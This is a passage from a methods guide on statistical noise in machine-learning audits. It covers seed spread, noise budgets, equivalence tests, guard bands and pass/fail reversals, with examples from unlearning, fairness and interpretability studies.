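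The amount of training data can affect the spread in the same way. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) examines networks that estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. On one dataset, the variance peaked at 500 training examples, where the typical error of a single-run score was 40.4% of the average over repeated runs. Results from a much smaller or larger training set would not have revealed this peak. Auditors who use small models as a proxy should therefore try at least two sizes and check whether the spread is stable between them.

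Developers usually save several checkpoints during a run, and an auditor can score the last few without any further training. The variation among these scores shows how much the reported number depends on when training stopped. But the checkpoints share the same initial weights and most of the same training history, so their scores can vary less than scores from separate runs would. If the model is still improving, part of the variation comes from that improvement rather than from noise.

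Averaging late checkpoints can also make a comparison look more conclusive than it is. When Wang compared two training runs on a set of software-engineering problems, averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score from 1.7 to 3.5. This is good evidence that those two runs differ, but not that the difference would hold with other training seeds.

The auditor can also repeat only the fine-tuning, starting from the same pretrained model each time, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did. This is the best substitute when the claim is about the fine-tuning itself, for example that a procedure removes harmful answers from this particular model. It leaves out variation from pretraining, so a report should call the result "fine-tuning seed spread from one pretrained model". Someone who applies the same fine-tuning to a newly pretrained model could see a larger spread.

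## Setting the budget below which a difference counts as noise

Suppose the software firm adds a data-cleaning step to its training recipe. One run of the old recipe scored 79.4% on the 500 messages, and one run of the new recipe scored 81.5%. The firm can claim an improvement only if this 2.1 pp gap exceeds its noise budget.

The word "budget" can also mean the number of samples an auditor collects, as it does in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026). Mitic and colleagues estimated how much weight 23 language models and 1,649 US adults give to five values, such as safety and autonomy, and compared how much those weights vary within each group. The models answered ten dilemmas in 21 wordings each, while people saw each dilemma in only one wording. The estimates for people therefore contained more random error, which made people look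 more varied. With all the data, the models covered 0.10% of the volume that people covered. When Mitic and colleagues limited the models to as many answers as people gave, the figure rose to 2.2%.

The two kinds of budget are related because taking more samples usually reduces the noise. For example, one model's profiles typically differed by 0.16 from wording to wording, but the average over 21 wordings has a standard error of 0.16/√21, or about 0.035.

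### Three ways to set a noise budget

An auditor can base a noise budget on seed spread, on a null control or on the practical importance of a difference.

| Basis | Question | How to find the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seed spread | Would another run of the same recipe differ this much? | Retrain with several seeds |
| Null control | How large a change appears where nothing happened? | Apply the whole procedure to a model without the effect |
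| Practical margin | How large a difference would change someone's decision? | Work out the cost of the extra errors |

The practical margin can be very different from the test's noise. If a firm sorts 10,000 messages a month and its staff can handle 100 more mistakes, its practical margin is 1 pp, however noisy the test is. When an audit can't detect a difference of 1 pp, the auditor needs more data, because widening the margin would only hide the audit's lack of precision.

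Seed spread is the right basis for the noise budget when the claim is about a training recipe. It is less useful when someone changes a finished checkpoint and measures it again, such as by refitting batch-normalization statistics, because nothing is retrained. The noise in that case comes from the refit itself, and a null control measures it directly.

### The smallest gap that two single runs can show

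If two runs of a recipe have independent random errors with standard deviation σ, each score has variance σ². The variances add when one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference has variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2·σ. When the recipes are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. The *resolvable gap* is therefore

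1.96·√2·σ ≈ 2.77σ

The firm's five earlier runs had a standard deviation of 1.3 pp, so its resolvable gap is 3.6 pp. A 2.1 pp improvement from one run of each recipe is well within the noise.

Comparing a gap with σ itself is a common mistake, because two runs of the same recipe differ by more than σ about 48% of the time and by more than 2σ about 16% of the time. Shen and Li's unlearning audit uses a margin of 1.2 pp based on seed spread. If that spread is a standard deviation, nearly half of all pairs of retrained models would differ by more than 1.2 pp, so a gap of that size between two separately trained models would not be evidence of a real difference.

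The factor of 1.96 applies only when σ is known. The firm estimated σ from five runs, which leaves four degrees of freedom, so it should use Student's t distribution and replace 1.96 with 2.78. That raises the resolvable gap to 5.1 pp. With m runs of each recipe, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/m). Five runs of each, with the same spread, would reduce the resolvable gap to about 1.9 pp, and an average improvement of 2.1 pp would count as more than noise.

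The resolvable gap limits false alarms, but it does not ensure that the auditor will detect a real difference. If the new recipe were better by exactly the resolvable gap, random error would put the observed difference below that gap half the time. The true difference has to be about 4σ for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The same formula applies to noise from test items when the errors in the two scores are independent. For scores near 50%, the smallest resolvable gap is 23 pp with 36 items and 6 pp with 500. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, reports that the order of the results changed when Verma expanded an evaluation from 36 to 500 samples, which is unsurprising given how large the resolvable gap is with 36. If both models answer the same items, their errors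 partly cancel and the resolvable gap can be smaller.

### Repeat passes over finished models

In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a noise floor of 1.93 pp alongside their results. Their benchmark has 1,586 images in which something suggests a wrong count, such as a package of six bottles printed with the number 24. They asked each model to count the objects, first with a plain question and then with a cue such as "Ignore numbers written in the image". By the formula above, a floor of 1.93 pp corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.70 pp.

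The main result doesn't depend on the exact floor, because the cue raised accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 pp across six models. The floor does matter for the ranking: Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.18% on the plain questions and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 25.05%, so this test doesn't justify placing one above the other.

The scores are averages over three passes through the questions. If 1.93 pp is the gap for single passes, the gap for averages of three is 1.93/√3, or 1.1 pp. A cue for the wrong kind of trap raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 1.68 pp, which counts as noise if the budget is 1.93 pp but not if it is 1.1 pp. Anyone who publishes a noise budget should therefore state how many runs each number it applies to is based on.

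The repeats also used the same finished models each time, so the noise floor doesn't include how much Astra's score would change if OpenAI trained it again with another seed. It leaves out variation from the choice of images and from changes in the procedure too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced "are there" with "are visible" in the questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 39.6% in a single pass. That 6.7 pp rise is more than three times the noise floor, with no change to the model. They note that the new wording can also change which objects a person would count, so the rise is not pure noise either. Repeating the test with either wording alone would not reveal this difference.

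### A margin for retrained models

*Nanopath* (2026) describes a public leaderboard for small models that interpret images of tissue. Contributors submit training recipes, and each model trains in about an hour on one GPU. The maintainers retrain promising submissions with different seeds. Under the original test suite, a rerun had to beat the leader's score by 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1, to take the lead. One recipe scored 0.6485 against its predecessor's 0.6444, a difference of 0.0041, and the maintainers did not promote it.

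Whether 0.006 is strict enough depends on the seed spread and on how well the maintainers know it. If the seed standard deviation σ is known, a margin of 0.006 covers 95% of differences between equally good recipes as long as σ is at most 0.0022. If σ is instead estimated from two recipes with three seeds each, the pooled variance is the sum of squared deviations from each recipe's own average, divided by four degrees of freedom (two per recipe). Its square root, the pooled standard deviation, must be no more than 0.0015 for the same coverage.

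For example, a pooled standard deviation of 0.0017 would give a 95% gap of 0.0047 if σ were known, and 0.0067 if σ were estimated with four degrees of freedom. The 0.006 margin lies between the two. A margin of 0.004 would be too small by either calculation, and the recipe that gained 0.0041 would have exceeded it. With so few seeds, uncertainty about σ can affect the margin more than the choice between 90% and 95% confidence.

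The margin is also specific to the test suite for which the maintainers set it. In September 2026 they expanded the classification part from four datasets to twelve, replaced two segmentation datasets and reweighted the final score. These changes can affect how much the score varies between seeds, so the old margin may be too wide or too narrow for the new suite. Finding out which requires new repeat runs.

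### Measuring the noise where nothing happened

In the unlearning audit, Shen and Li needed to know how much a refit changes a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to unlearning. They began with a budget of 0.800 pp, taken from another paper's worst case, then refitted checkpoints with no data removed and obtained 0.698 pp. Allowing for the spread among ten independently trained reference models raised the budget to 0.736 pp.

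The adjustments are small, but one changes whether a result counts as noise. After its refit, a checkpoint in the release landed 0.730 pp past a pass mark, which is above the budget of 0.698 but below 0.736 and 0.800. Shen and Li point out that the excess over 0.698 is far smaller than that budget's uncertainty, so it would be unwise to base a claim on it. Because a budget is itself an estimate, an auditor should treat results close to it as doubtful.

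They also trained 45 unlearned checkpoints with a different architecture on the same kind of images. The five starting models, from which nothing had been removed, gave a budget of 0.085 pp, less than an eighth of the 0.736 pp for the released models. An auditor who applied the larger budget to the new models would dismiss a shift of 0.5 pp as noise, although it is about six times the budget from their own null control. If the auditor applied the smaller budget to the released models, ordinary effects of refitting would look like findings.

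Seed-based margins vary just as much. In the same 45 checkpoints, the margin for accuracy was 1.87 pp on the removed images, 1.29 pp on the kept images and 0.80 pp on the test set. For a group of networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the margins were 0.323, 0.005 and 0.044 pp. Shen and Li considered that group's kept-image and test margins too small to be useful and counted no shifts on those measures. That seems right, since a budget of 0.005 pp would make almost any change count as an effect. An auditor should measure a separate budget for each number and each group of models.

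A null control has to pass through every step that could create a false effect. In DecoyCount, for example, cues for the wrong trap add an instruction to the question without naming the problem in the image. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, these cues raised accuracy by 2.37 pp, slightly above the noise floor from repeat passes, while the right cue raised it by 12.08 pp. About a fifth of the right cue's apparent benefit may therefore come from simply adding an instruction. But for images with misleading printed numbers, an irrelevant cue raised accuracy by about 11 pp, so an average budget of 2.37 pp would be far too small for a claim about those images.

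### When a control disqualifies the measurement

Sometimes the null control shows a larger effect than the models under test. Shen and Li tried to measure how far a refit moved unlearned models along a scale meant to reflect forgetting. The unlearned models moved by 0.019 on average, while the control, a model that had never unlearned anything, moved by 0.064. They abandoned the measure because they had decided beforehand to do so if the control moved by more than 0.02.

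A second kind of check is a *positive control*, a case where the effect is known to be present. Without one, an auditor can mistake an insensitive measurement for evidence that nothing happened. Shen and Li also ran an attack that tries to tell images used in training from unseen ones. Its median accuracy was 51.8%. Guessing gives 50%, and they had required at least 55%. They therefore called the attack unreadable on these models instead of reporting no trace of the removed data.

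*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example where a positive control scored lower than the null. The score measures how much of one direction in a model's activations lies within a small set of other directions, here three associated with moral judgments, and runs from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). For the null, Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations, and 5% of them scored above 0.557. The positive control, a set of directions known to concern morality, scored between 0.40 and 0.47.

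If a direction associated with refusing requests scored 0.3 on this test, that would not show that refusal is unrelated to morality, because even the known moral directions fail. They fail because of where in the text the activations were measured. Activations at that position vary in only about 14.7 effective dimensions, so a random direction typically scores √(3/14.7), or 0.45, on a set of three, which is about what the moral directions score.

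A null can also be so high that almost nothing could exceed it. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension carried 59% of the variance in the activations. Nearly all the random directions aligned with it, and the 95th percentile of the null reached 0.92. Raising the budget to 0.92 would control false alarms but leave almost no room for a real effect. Reblitz-Richardson proposes rescaling each dimension to the same variance before measuring. These examples come from one research program, which established each failure on only one or two of four models. Still, running a positive control takes little effort, and a failure is easy to recognize.

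### Why the budget has to come before the results

An auditor who sees the results first can choose a budget that gives the answer they prefer. In the unlearning audit, raising the margin from 1.0 to 1.5 pp would have cut the number of displaced checkpoints from 56 to 31, and either margin is defensible. Shen and Li recorded their protocol and margin on 29 August 2026 and began the main measurements the next day.

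A fixed limit is useful only if the auditor reports when a result exceeds it. In their study of quantization, Shen and Li required two rounds of measurement to agree on the accuracy of the unquantized models. The largest disagreement was 0.033 pp, caused by a single image that was classified correctly in one round and incorrectly in the other. This exceeded their limit, and they reported the check as failed. The discrepancy is harmless, but readers can judge that for themselves because Shen and Li did not change the limit.

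Fixing the budget early matters even more when people can try again. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study public challenges that accept a change to a program whenever it beats the best score so far. If the check compares one new run with one run of the current best and requires no margin, it accepts half of all changes that do nothing, because the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. They tested this by training a small language model with only a variable renamed, and the check accepted the change in 8 of 20 trials. This fits the prediction, but 20 trials are too few to measure the rate well (the 95% interval runs from 19% to 64%).

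With one run on each side, a change with no effect exceeds a margin δ with probability 1 − Φ(δ/(√2·σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this probability for several margins, and the chance of exceeding the margin at least once in 20 independent attempts, each with new runs on both sides.

| Margin | One attempt | At least one pass in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost 100% |
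| σ | 24% | over 99% |
| 2σ | 8% | 81% |
| 2.77σ (the resolvable gap) | 2.5% | 40% |
| 4σ | 0.2% | 5% |

The resolvable gap is thus a budget for one planned comparison. A leaderboard that receives hundreds of submissions needs a larger margin or a second test. *Nanopath* had logged 1,269 runs by September 2026, so its retraining of promising submissions probably prevents more false leaders than its margin does.

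Useless changes that pass are also credited with gains they didn't produce. With no margin, their average observed gain is √2·σ·√(2/π), or about 1.13σ. Zanolini and Le prove more generally that, when noise is normally distributed, a payment rule that rewards real improvements and never takes money back will, on average, also pay something for changes that do nothing. Part of their remedy is to calculate the payment from fresh runs. An auditor can likewise use one set of runs to decide whether a difference counts and another to estimate its size.

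A submitter may also be able to exploit noise that repeated runs don't reveal. In ECDSA.Fail, a circuit-improvement challenge, the scorer always gives the same submission the same score, so a noise budget based on repeated runs would be zero. But a number inside the submission determines the test inputs, and contestants can privately try different numbers until they get a favorable set. Zanolini and Le report that 19 of 400 accepted submissions changed only that number. They recommend drawing the test inputs after submission, because no margin based on repeated runs would account for this selection.

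### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

When a measured difference is smaller than the resolvable gap, the true difference could be zero, or it could be important but hidden by noise. An auditor who wants to claim that nothing important changed needs an *equivalence test*, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The test assumes that the difference is at least as large as a margin M and checks whether the data rule this out.

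The standard method uses two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference could be −M or lower, and the other whether it could be +M or higher. If d is the estimated difference and SE its standard error, the auditor claims equivalence only when both

(d + M)/SE and (M − d)/SE

exceed the critical value for a one-sided test at 5%. This is the same as asking whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −M and +M. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each test puts 5% in one tail, and the true difference can't lie beyond both limits at once.

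Shen and Li distinguish three outcomes. A result is *equivalent* if the interval lies entirely within the margin, *different* if it lies entirely outside, and *unresolved* if it includes values on both sides of a limit. They applied this test to the average shift of each unlearning method, with M = 1.2 pp. The following results are for accuracy on the kept data.

| Method | Average shift | 90% interval | Outcome |
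|---|---|---|---|
| CF-k | +0.05 pp | +0.01 to +0.10 pp | equivalent |
| AdvNegGrad | +1.92 pp | +1.49 to +2.34 pp | different |
| Bad teaching | +2.23 pp | +0.08 to +4.38 pp | unresolved |

None of these intervals contains zero, so all three shifts would be significant in an ordinary test at the 10% level. Reporting only that result would draw attention to a CF-k shift of just 0.05 pp and obscure the uncertainty about bad teaching, whose true average shift could be negligible or more than 4 pp. "Different" here refers to a comparison between a method's shift and a margin, not between two methods.

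The outcome can depend on which results the auditor treats as independent. For bad teaching, grouping the checkpoints by training seed gives an interval for forget accuracy of +1.91 to +3.02 pp, which counts as different. Grouping them by the three variants of the procedure gives −0.12 to +5.06 pp, which is unresolved. Shen and Li had decided in advance to use the wider of two intervals that take the variants into account, so they made no claim about the method's average. If they had fixed only the margin, they could have chosen the grouping after seeing the results, which is a good reason to fix the analysis in advance as well.

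### Planting a known effect

An auditor can find out what a design can detect by adding an effect of known size to real data and rerunning the analysis. Shen and Li subtracted each method's average shift from its measured shifts, which made the true average exactly zero and left the differences between checkpoints unchanged. They then added either 0 or 3 pp to every checkpoint. The table shows the intervals for forget accuracy.

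| Method | Checkpoints | Planted 0 pp | Planted 3 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad teaching | 18 | −2.59 to +2.59 pp, unresolved | +0.41 to +5.59 pp, unresolved |
| Negative gradient | 45 | −0.34 to +0.34 pp, equivalent | +2.66 to +3.34 pp, different |
| Random labels | 8 | −0.59 to +0.59 pp, equivalent | +2.41 to +3.59 pp, different |

For bad teaching, the analysis could not recognize a true zero or a true shift of 3 pp. The result would have been unresolved in either case, so the real result is no evidence for or against an effect of that size. The main problem is that three variants this different are too few to estimate an average. If further variants differed as much as these do, a rough calculation suggests that at least seven would be needed before even an estimate of exactly zero could count as equivalent. The number of checkpoints matters less, since random labels has only eight and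 gives the right answer in both cases.

A procedure's *detection floor* is the smallest effect it reliably finds, and it is usually higher than the noise budget. Shen and Li planted a shift of 1.5 pp in 150 single checkpoints, and their ten-refit rule found it in 134. When they raised the shift to 2.0 pp, the rule found it in all 150. The rule would therefore miss some true shifts between 1.2 and 2.0 pp, so they describe their total of 47 as a minimum.

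A planted effect tests a procedure only if the procedure could get it wrong. Shen and Li found that some of their earlier checks with a planted zero were uninformative, because no data could have led the rule to report an effect. They then measured the false-alarm rate with the planted effect exactly at the margin, where mistakes are most likely.

A detection floor also keeps an auditor from overstating a null result. In another experiment, Shen and Li compared two unlearning procedures that had changed a network's weights by similar amounts, to see whether outdated normalization statistics mattered more under one of them. In the only matched comparison where the models still met their criteria, the largest difference for any seed was 0.53 pp. The detection floor was 12.93 pp, so the comparison could have missed even a 10 pp effect, and Shen and Li reported it as unresolved.

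## Deciding a pass or fail close to the threshold

Many audits allow only a pass or a fail, not an unresolved result. On the firm's test of 500 messages, a pass mark of 78% means 390 correct answers. If one team counts 390 and a second team repeating the audit counts 389, the verdict changes from a pass to a fail, although the scores differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

A *verdict crossing* is a reversal of the pass or fail verdict caused by a change of measuring convention. A change that shifts a score by δ can reverse the verdict only if the score lies within |δ| of the threshold and the shift is towards it. The risk therefore depends as much on the score's distance from the threshold as on the size of the shift.

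Zhang and Chu (2026) found an extreme case in *Same Model, Different People*, a preprint on fairness audits. They had a small language model classify people by income, and the audit passed if the shares of men and women classified as high earners differed by at most 0.05. With survey weights that make the records represent California's population, the gap was 0.04999. When they ran the same model in TF32, a faster mode on NVIDIA chips that rounds numbers more coarsely before multiplying them, the gap rose to 0.0501 and the audit failed. The gap's standard error was 0.0062, more than fifty times the change.

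### The guard band

Inspectors of manufactured parts have long faced this problem. Under ISO 14253-1, an international standard for such inspections, a supplier can claim that a part conforms only if its measured size is inside the permitted limit by at least the measurement uncertainty. A customer can reject the part as non-conforming only if its measured size is outside the limit by at least that much. *JCGM 106* (2012), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, calls the interval between the permitted limit and the stricter acceptance limit a *guard band*.

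For a measured value x that should not exceed a threshold T, a guard band of width w gives three outcomes:

- pass if x ≤ T − w
- fail if x ≥ T + w
- unresolved if x lies between them

For a minimum score, such as the firm's 78%, the directions are reversed. In an audit, w is the noise budget.

If the measurement error is normally distributed with standard deviation u, a model whose true value is exactly at the threshold passes half the time without a guard band. With a guard band of w = 1.64u, it passes 5% of the time, and a worse model passes less often. The firm's test has a standard error of about 1.8 pp, so w is about 3 pp. A score of 81% or more passes, 75% or less fails, and the original 80% is unresolved.

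That calculation covers only random error. If auditors might use different conventions, w must also cover the shift that a change of convention normally produces, which a null control can measure. A value then has to move by at least 2w to go from a clear pass to a clear fail.

### Applying it to MU-Bench

MU-Bench accepts a checkpoint if its forget and test accuracies differ by at most 0.05. Shen and Li used their noise budget of 0.736 pp, or 0.00736, to screen crossings between pass and fail, but it can also serve as a guard band around the threshold. Differences between 0.0426 and 0.0574 would then be reported as unresolved.

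One of their checkpoints had unlearned 2% of its training data by bad teaching. Its gap was 0.0414 as shipped and 0.0573 after they refitted its batch-normalization statistics. As shipped, the checkpoint passes both under MU-Bench's own rule and with the guard band. After the refit, it fails under MU-Bench's rule and is unresolved with the guard band.

Both results are close to the edges of the zone. The gap moved by 1.59 pp, more than the zone's 1.47 pp width, but it started only 0.12 pp below the zone and ended inside it, less than 0.01 pp short of a clear fail. With the earlier, slightly smaller noise budget, the second result would have been a fail. A guard band therefore replaces one sharp boundary with two, but an error at either one only changes a pass or a fail to "unresolved", or the reverse, which is less serious than changing a pass to a fail.

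Shen and Li list the gaps before and after the refit for 12 CIFAR-100 checkpoints whose verdicts changed. The guard band treats them as follows:

| MU-Bench's rule | Checkpoints | As shipped, with the guard band | After the refit, with the guard band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass becomes fail | 4 | pass | unresolved |
| Pass becomes fail | 4 | unresolved | unresolved |
| Fail becomes pass | 4 | unresolved | unresolved |

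None of the 12 moves from a clear pass to a clear fail or the other way, and eight keep the same outcome.

This budget does not quite fit the criterion, because Shen and Li define it as how far a single accuracy moves, while the criterion uses the difference between two. That difference stays the same if both accuracies rise equally, and it can change by more than either if they move in opposite directions. For bad teaching, the refit raised forget accuracy by 2.47 pp on average and test accuracy by 1.86 pp, so the difference changed by only 0.61 pp on average. An auditor who wants a guard band for this criterion should refit the null models and record how much the difference changes.

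### Counting the crossings

Shen and Li put the changed verdicts through several checks:

| Check | Crossings | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes on Shen and Li's own measurements | 14 | MU-Bench |
| It also changes when they start from the release's published number | 12 | MU-Bench |
| The result lands past the threshold by more than the 0.736 pp budget | 4 | 2 from MU-Bench, 2 from Unlearning Comparator |
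| It lands past the budget and crosses on all ten refits | 2 | MU-Bench |

Two of the four come from the second release, so the four are not a subset of the twelve. The second release has its own criterion, which requires a checkpoint to get at least 95% of the kept training images right and at most 10% of the removed ones. Four of the checkpoints examined from that release failed as shipped, and two of those passed after the refit. Accuracy on the kept images rose from 94.97% to 98.56% in one and from 89.99% to 99.51% in the other, where accuracy on the removed class stayed at zero. Even with a guard band of 0.736 pp, the second checkpoint would be a clear fail before the refit and a clear pass after it.

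The two crossings that hold in every check both involve CIFAR-10 models. The CIFAR-100 results are less stable. When Shen and Li started from the published numbers, six CIFAR-100 passes became fails, four of them in all ten refits, one in nine and one in six. The number of CIFAR-100 crossings ranged from 6 to 9 across the refits.

Crossings should also have been possible among the 45 VGG-16 checkpoints that Shen and Li trained themselves, because they chose the strength of each unlearning procedure to bring the gap between forget and test accuracy near 5 pp. The refit displaced 20 of these checkpoints but changed none of the 45 verdicts.

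The refit changed no verdicts, mainly because of the direction in which it shifted the gap. It usually raised forget accuracy more than test accuracy, which widened the gap in 33 of the 45 checkpoints. But 30 of the 45 were already above the limit, where only a narrower gap could have changed the verdict. The models were also not very close to the limit, since even the best setting that Shen and Li found left a typical gap 2 pp away from it. The checkpoint that came closest to crossing the limit missed it by 0.204 pp.

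The verdict changed for 12 of the 113 CIFAR-100 checkpoints tested, or about 11%. That rate is a poor guide to other releases, because it depends on how many models lie near the limit. If the gaps in a release were spread evenly from 0 to 0.10 and a refit widened each by 0.01, about 10% would cross the limit. If every gap were below 0.03, the same refit would change no verdict. Shen and Li therefore call their finding an existence result. It refutes the assumption that a published verdict can't depend on the stored statistics, but a developer can't use it to estimate the risk for a new model.

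### Rounding, deployment and a new training seed

Fairness audits are a useful comparison because Zhang and Chu measured three kinds of change on the same task. They kept the audit records and code fixed and audited models that predicted income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission. Each audit compared groups by race, sex or another attribute. The table shows the results for one small neural network. The 60 verdicts include whether a gap between groups is within 0.05, whether it is statistically significant, and whether the least-selected group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most-selected group's.

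| What changed | Decisions changed in each task | Verdicts changed, out of 60 | Largest change in a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the arithmetic | 0 to 31 (at most 0.04%) | 0 | 0.0022 |
| A reduced-precision version for deployment | 8 to 860 (at most 1.1%) | 5 | 0.039 |
| A new training seed | 1,587 to 2,594 (3.4% to 8.0%) | 6 | 0.059 |

The new seed changed far more decisions than the reduced-precision versions did, but it changed only one more verdict. Many changed decisions cancel out in a group's selection rate because some people gain a positive decision while others in the same group lose one. Most measured values are also too far from their limits for a small shift to change the verdict.

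The last two rows are not quite comparable because the five verdicts changed under at least one of seven deployment versions, while the six changed under a single retrained network. Retraining with another seed could have changed, say, two verdicts or twelve. Two of the five changes were in whether a gap was within 0.05, but none of the six were.

A new seed matters for a claim about the training recipe, while a change of arithmetic or precision can alter the decisions of the model that passed the audit. If a hospital moves an audited model to a cheaper chip, some patients near the cutoff may get a different decision even though nobody retrained the model. Standard 32-bit arithmetic, however, changed none of a small language model's 204,204 decisions on three different chips, compared with a 64-bit reference.

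The clearest reversal came from an audit of how Mistral Small 3.2, a larger language model, predicted employment for men and women. In 32-bit arithmetic, the model classified 45% of people as employed, and the rates for men and women differed by 5.67 percentage points, so it failed. An 8-bit version on different serving software classified 54% as employed, with a gap of 4.17 percentage points, so it passed.

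The 8-bit version passed because it gave more people of both sexes a positive prediction, which doesn't mean that it is fairer. When Zhang and Chu made it select as many people as the 32-bit version, its gap was 5.41 pp, which fails. The 95% sampling interval for the original gap ran from 4.3 to 7.0 pp, which gives a w of about 1.35 pp and an unresolved zone from 3.65 to 6.35 pp. A guard band would have prevented the reversal, because both versions' gaps lie inside that zone.

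The same study gives a rough idea of how many verdicts a guard band would withhold. Across all the models that Zhang and Chu ran in reduced precision, they reached 80 verdicts on whether a gap was within 0.05. In 22 of these, the sampling interval included 0.05, so a guard band as wide as that interval would have left them unresolved. Those 22 included all eight verdicts that changed, so the auditor would have avoided eight reversals but also withheld 14 verdicts that never changed. For 60 of the 80, Zhang and Chu made this split only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

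They also found an exception when they changed the small language model's cutoff so that it classified a more realistic share of people as employed. Running the model in 8-bit precision reduced its gap in error rates between men and women from 7.36 to 4.58 pp, below the 5 pp threshold, even though the sampling interval for the first figure (6.5 to 8.1 pp) was well above it. The 8-bit version changed over 10,000 decisions, or 13% of them. A guard band based on sampling error isn't designed for a shift this large, though here it would still have changed the 8-bit version's pass to an unresolved result.

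### When the conclusion is not near any threshold

A guard band helps when different conventions give similar numbers on either side of a limit, but not when they give entirely different answers. In the preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied *circuits*, the internal parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit could be part of that documentation.

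Mahale looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. The search requires choices such as how to disable a connection, how to measure the effect and how many connections to keep. Mahale took the options for each choice from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its location in the network and its size.

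If n(c) analyses give conclusion c and N is the total number, the share of pairs that disagree is

F = 1 − (sum of n(c)(n(c) − 1) over all c) / (N(N − 1))

Here F was 73.2%. The most common conclusion, a large circuit mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, a small circuit mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5%.

| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs that still disagreed |
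|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random choice of prompts | 73.1% |
| The measure of a circuit's effect | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit, with size also left out of the conclusion | 27.1% |

Fixing the choice of prompts made almost no difference, so averaging over more prompt seeds would not make the conclusions agree. F stayed between 72% and 75% when Mahale halved or doubled the boundaries between "small" and "large", so the boundaries don't explain the disagreement either. The circuits differed greatly, and half of all pairs shared at most about 4% of their connections. The GPT-2 weights never changed, so these figures don't include variation from training.

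The calculation behind the 73.2% gives every surviving combination equal weight, but most people use a few popular settings, so the figure is probably not the chance that two real analysts would disagree. More than half the combinations produced no circuit, and one of the four measures accounts for 52% of those that remain. The study also covers only one model and one task. Even so, 27.1% is high for a statement as simple as "early", "middle" or "late", and relying on such a statement from a single analysis would be unwise.

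Mahale proposes accepting a conclusion only if a large enough share of the defensible analyses reach it. The most lenient limit in the study is 80%, and the leading conclusion had a share of only 41.1%. For conclusions stated in words, this rule is a reasonable counterpart to a guard band, but the share depends on which analyses someone counts as defensible.

### Who has to settle an unresolved result

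A guard band protects customers from bad models that pass by luck, but it also makes good models more likely to fail. If the firm's model has a true accuracy of 81%, 3 pp above the pass mark, it will clear the guard band only about half the time. To have a 95% chance of passing a test with 500 messages, it needs a true accuracy of about 84%.

The firm can lower the score needed to pass by paying for a larger test. With about 1,200 messages, w falls to 2 pp, so a score of 80% would be enough. However, more data won't settle a result that is unresolved because two conventions give different verdicts. Someone has to decide which convention the claim is about, preferably before anyone sees the numbers. If the claim about the MU-Bench checkpoint covers only the file as shipped, the relevant gap is 0.0414, but if it also covers customers who recompute the statistics, the result remains unresolved.

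ISO 14253-1 counts the uncertainty against whoever is trying to prove something. A firm that wants to advertise a pass must show that its model clears the threshold by at least w, and a critic who wants to call the model a failure must show that it misses by at least w. This rule works well for public claims, but a regulator who must either permit or forbid a release also needs a default for results within w of the threshold.

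The default for unresolved models affects how carefully developers test. If the regulator lets these models through, a developer with a weak model benefits from a small, noisy test. With only 100 messages, for example, the firm's guard band would be nearly 7 pp wide, and the model would clearly fail only at a score of about 71% or less. Making unresolved models wait gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test. This seems preferable where the developer can afford more testing and a wrong pass would harm other people, as when somebody has asked for their data to be deleted. It is harder to justify for a small developer whose model poses little risk.

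If a verdict depends on the numerical precision, Zhang and Chu would require the company that deploys the model to use only configurations that the auditor has tested or pay for an audit of the others. They want the auditor to choose which configurations count, because a company could pick the one that passes. Mahale would let the company that files an explanation declare the set of defensible analyses, with a citation for each. That is easier for a regulator to run, but it allows the selection that Zhang and Chu warn about, since a company could omit published methods that give an inconvenient answer.

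The extra measurements are often affordable. On a rented H100 chip, the small language model cost about $42 per million decisions in 32-bit arithmetic and $6 in a common 16-bit format. The difference grows with model size, and for Mistral Small the 32-bit runs took 22.5 times as much computing time. While a result stays unresolved, the people closest to the cutoff bear the risk that their decisions will change. In the readmission task, the 8-bit version of the small model changed 822 of 19,938 decisions about which hospital stays to flag for extra support. That model predicted readmission hardly better than chance and no hospital used it, but if a deployed model's precision changed, patients and their doctors might not know.

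## Writing the record that goes beside the number

The second team in the firm's dispute could have found the cause of its 2.6 percentage-point gap in an afternoon if the auditor had published half a page of details alongside the 80% figure. Those details should let a stranger run the same test on the same model and know how close the result must be to the published figure to count as a reproduction.

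### A template with seven lines

| Line | What to write | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Repository, revision and a hash of the files | Someone tests a different file under the same name |
| Meaning of the number | One checkpoint's score, or a mean over a stated number of training seeds; whether it covers only these test items or others like them | Readers take a recipe's average for the score of the file they download |
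| Fitting steps | For each step, the data, their processing, the fitting rule and the number of examples | Nobody can repeat the fit or tell how much the number depends on it |
| Seed spread | The number of training runs, what varied between them, every score, and a standard deviation or range | Nobody can judge whether another recipe is better |
| Noise budget | Its size, the comparison it applies to, and how and when the auditor set it | Anyone can pick a budget after seeing the gap |
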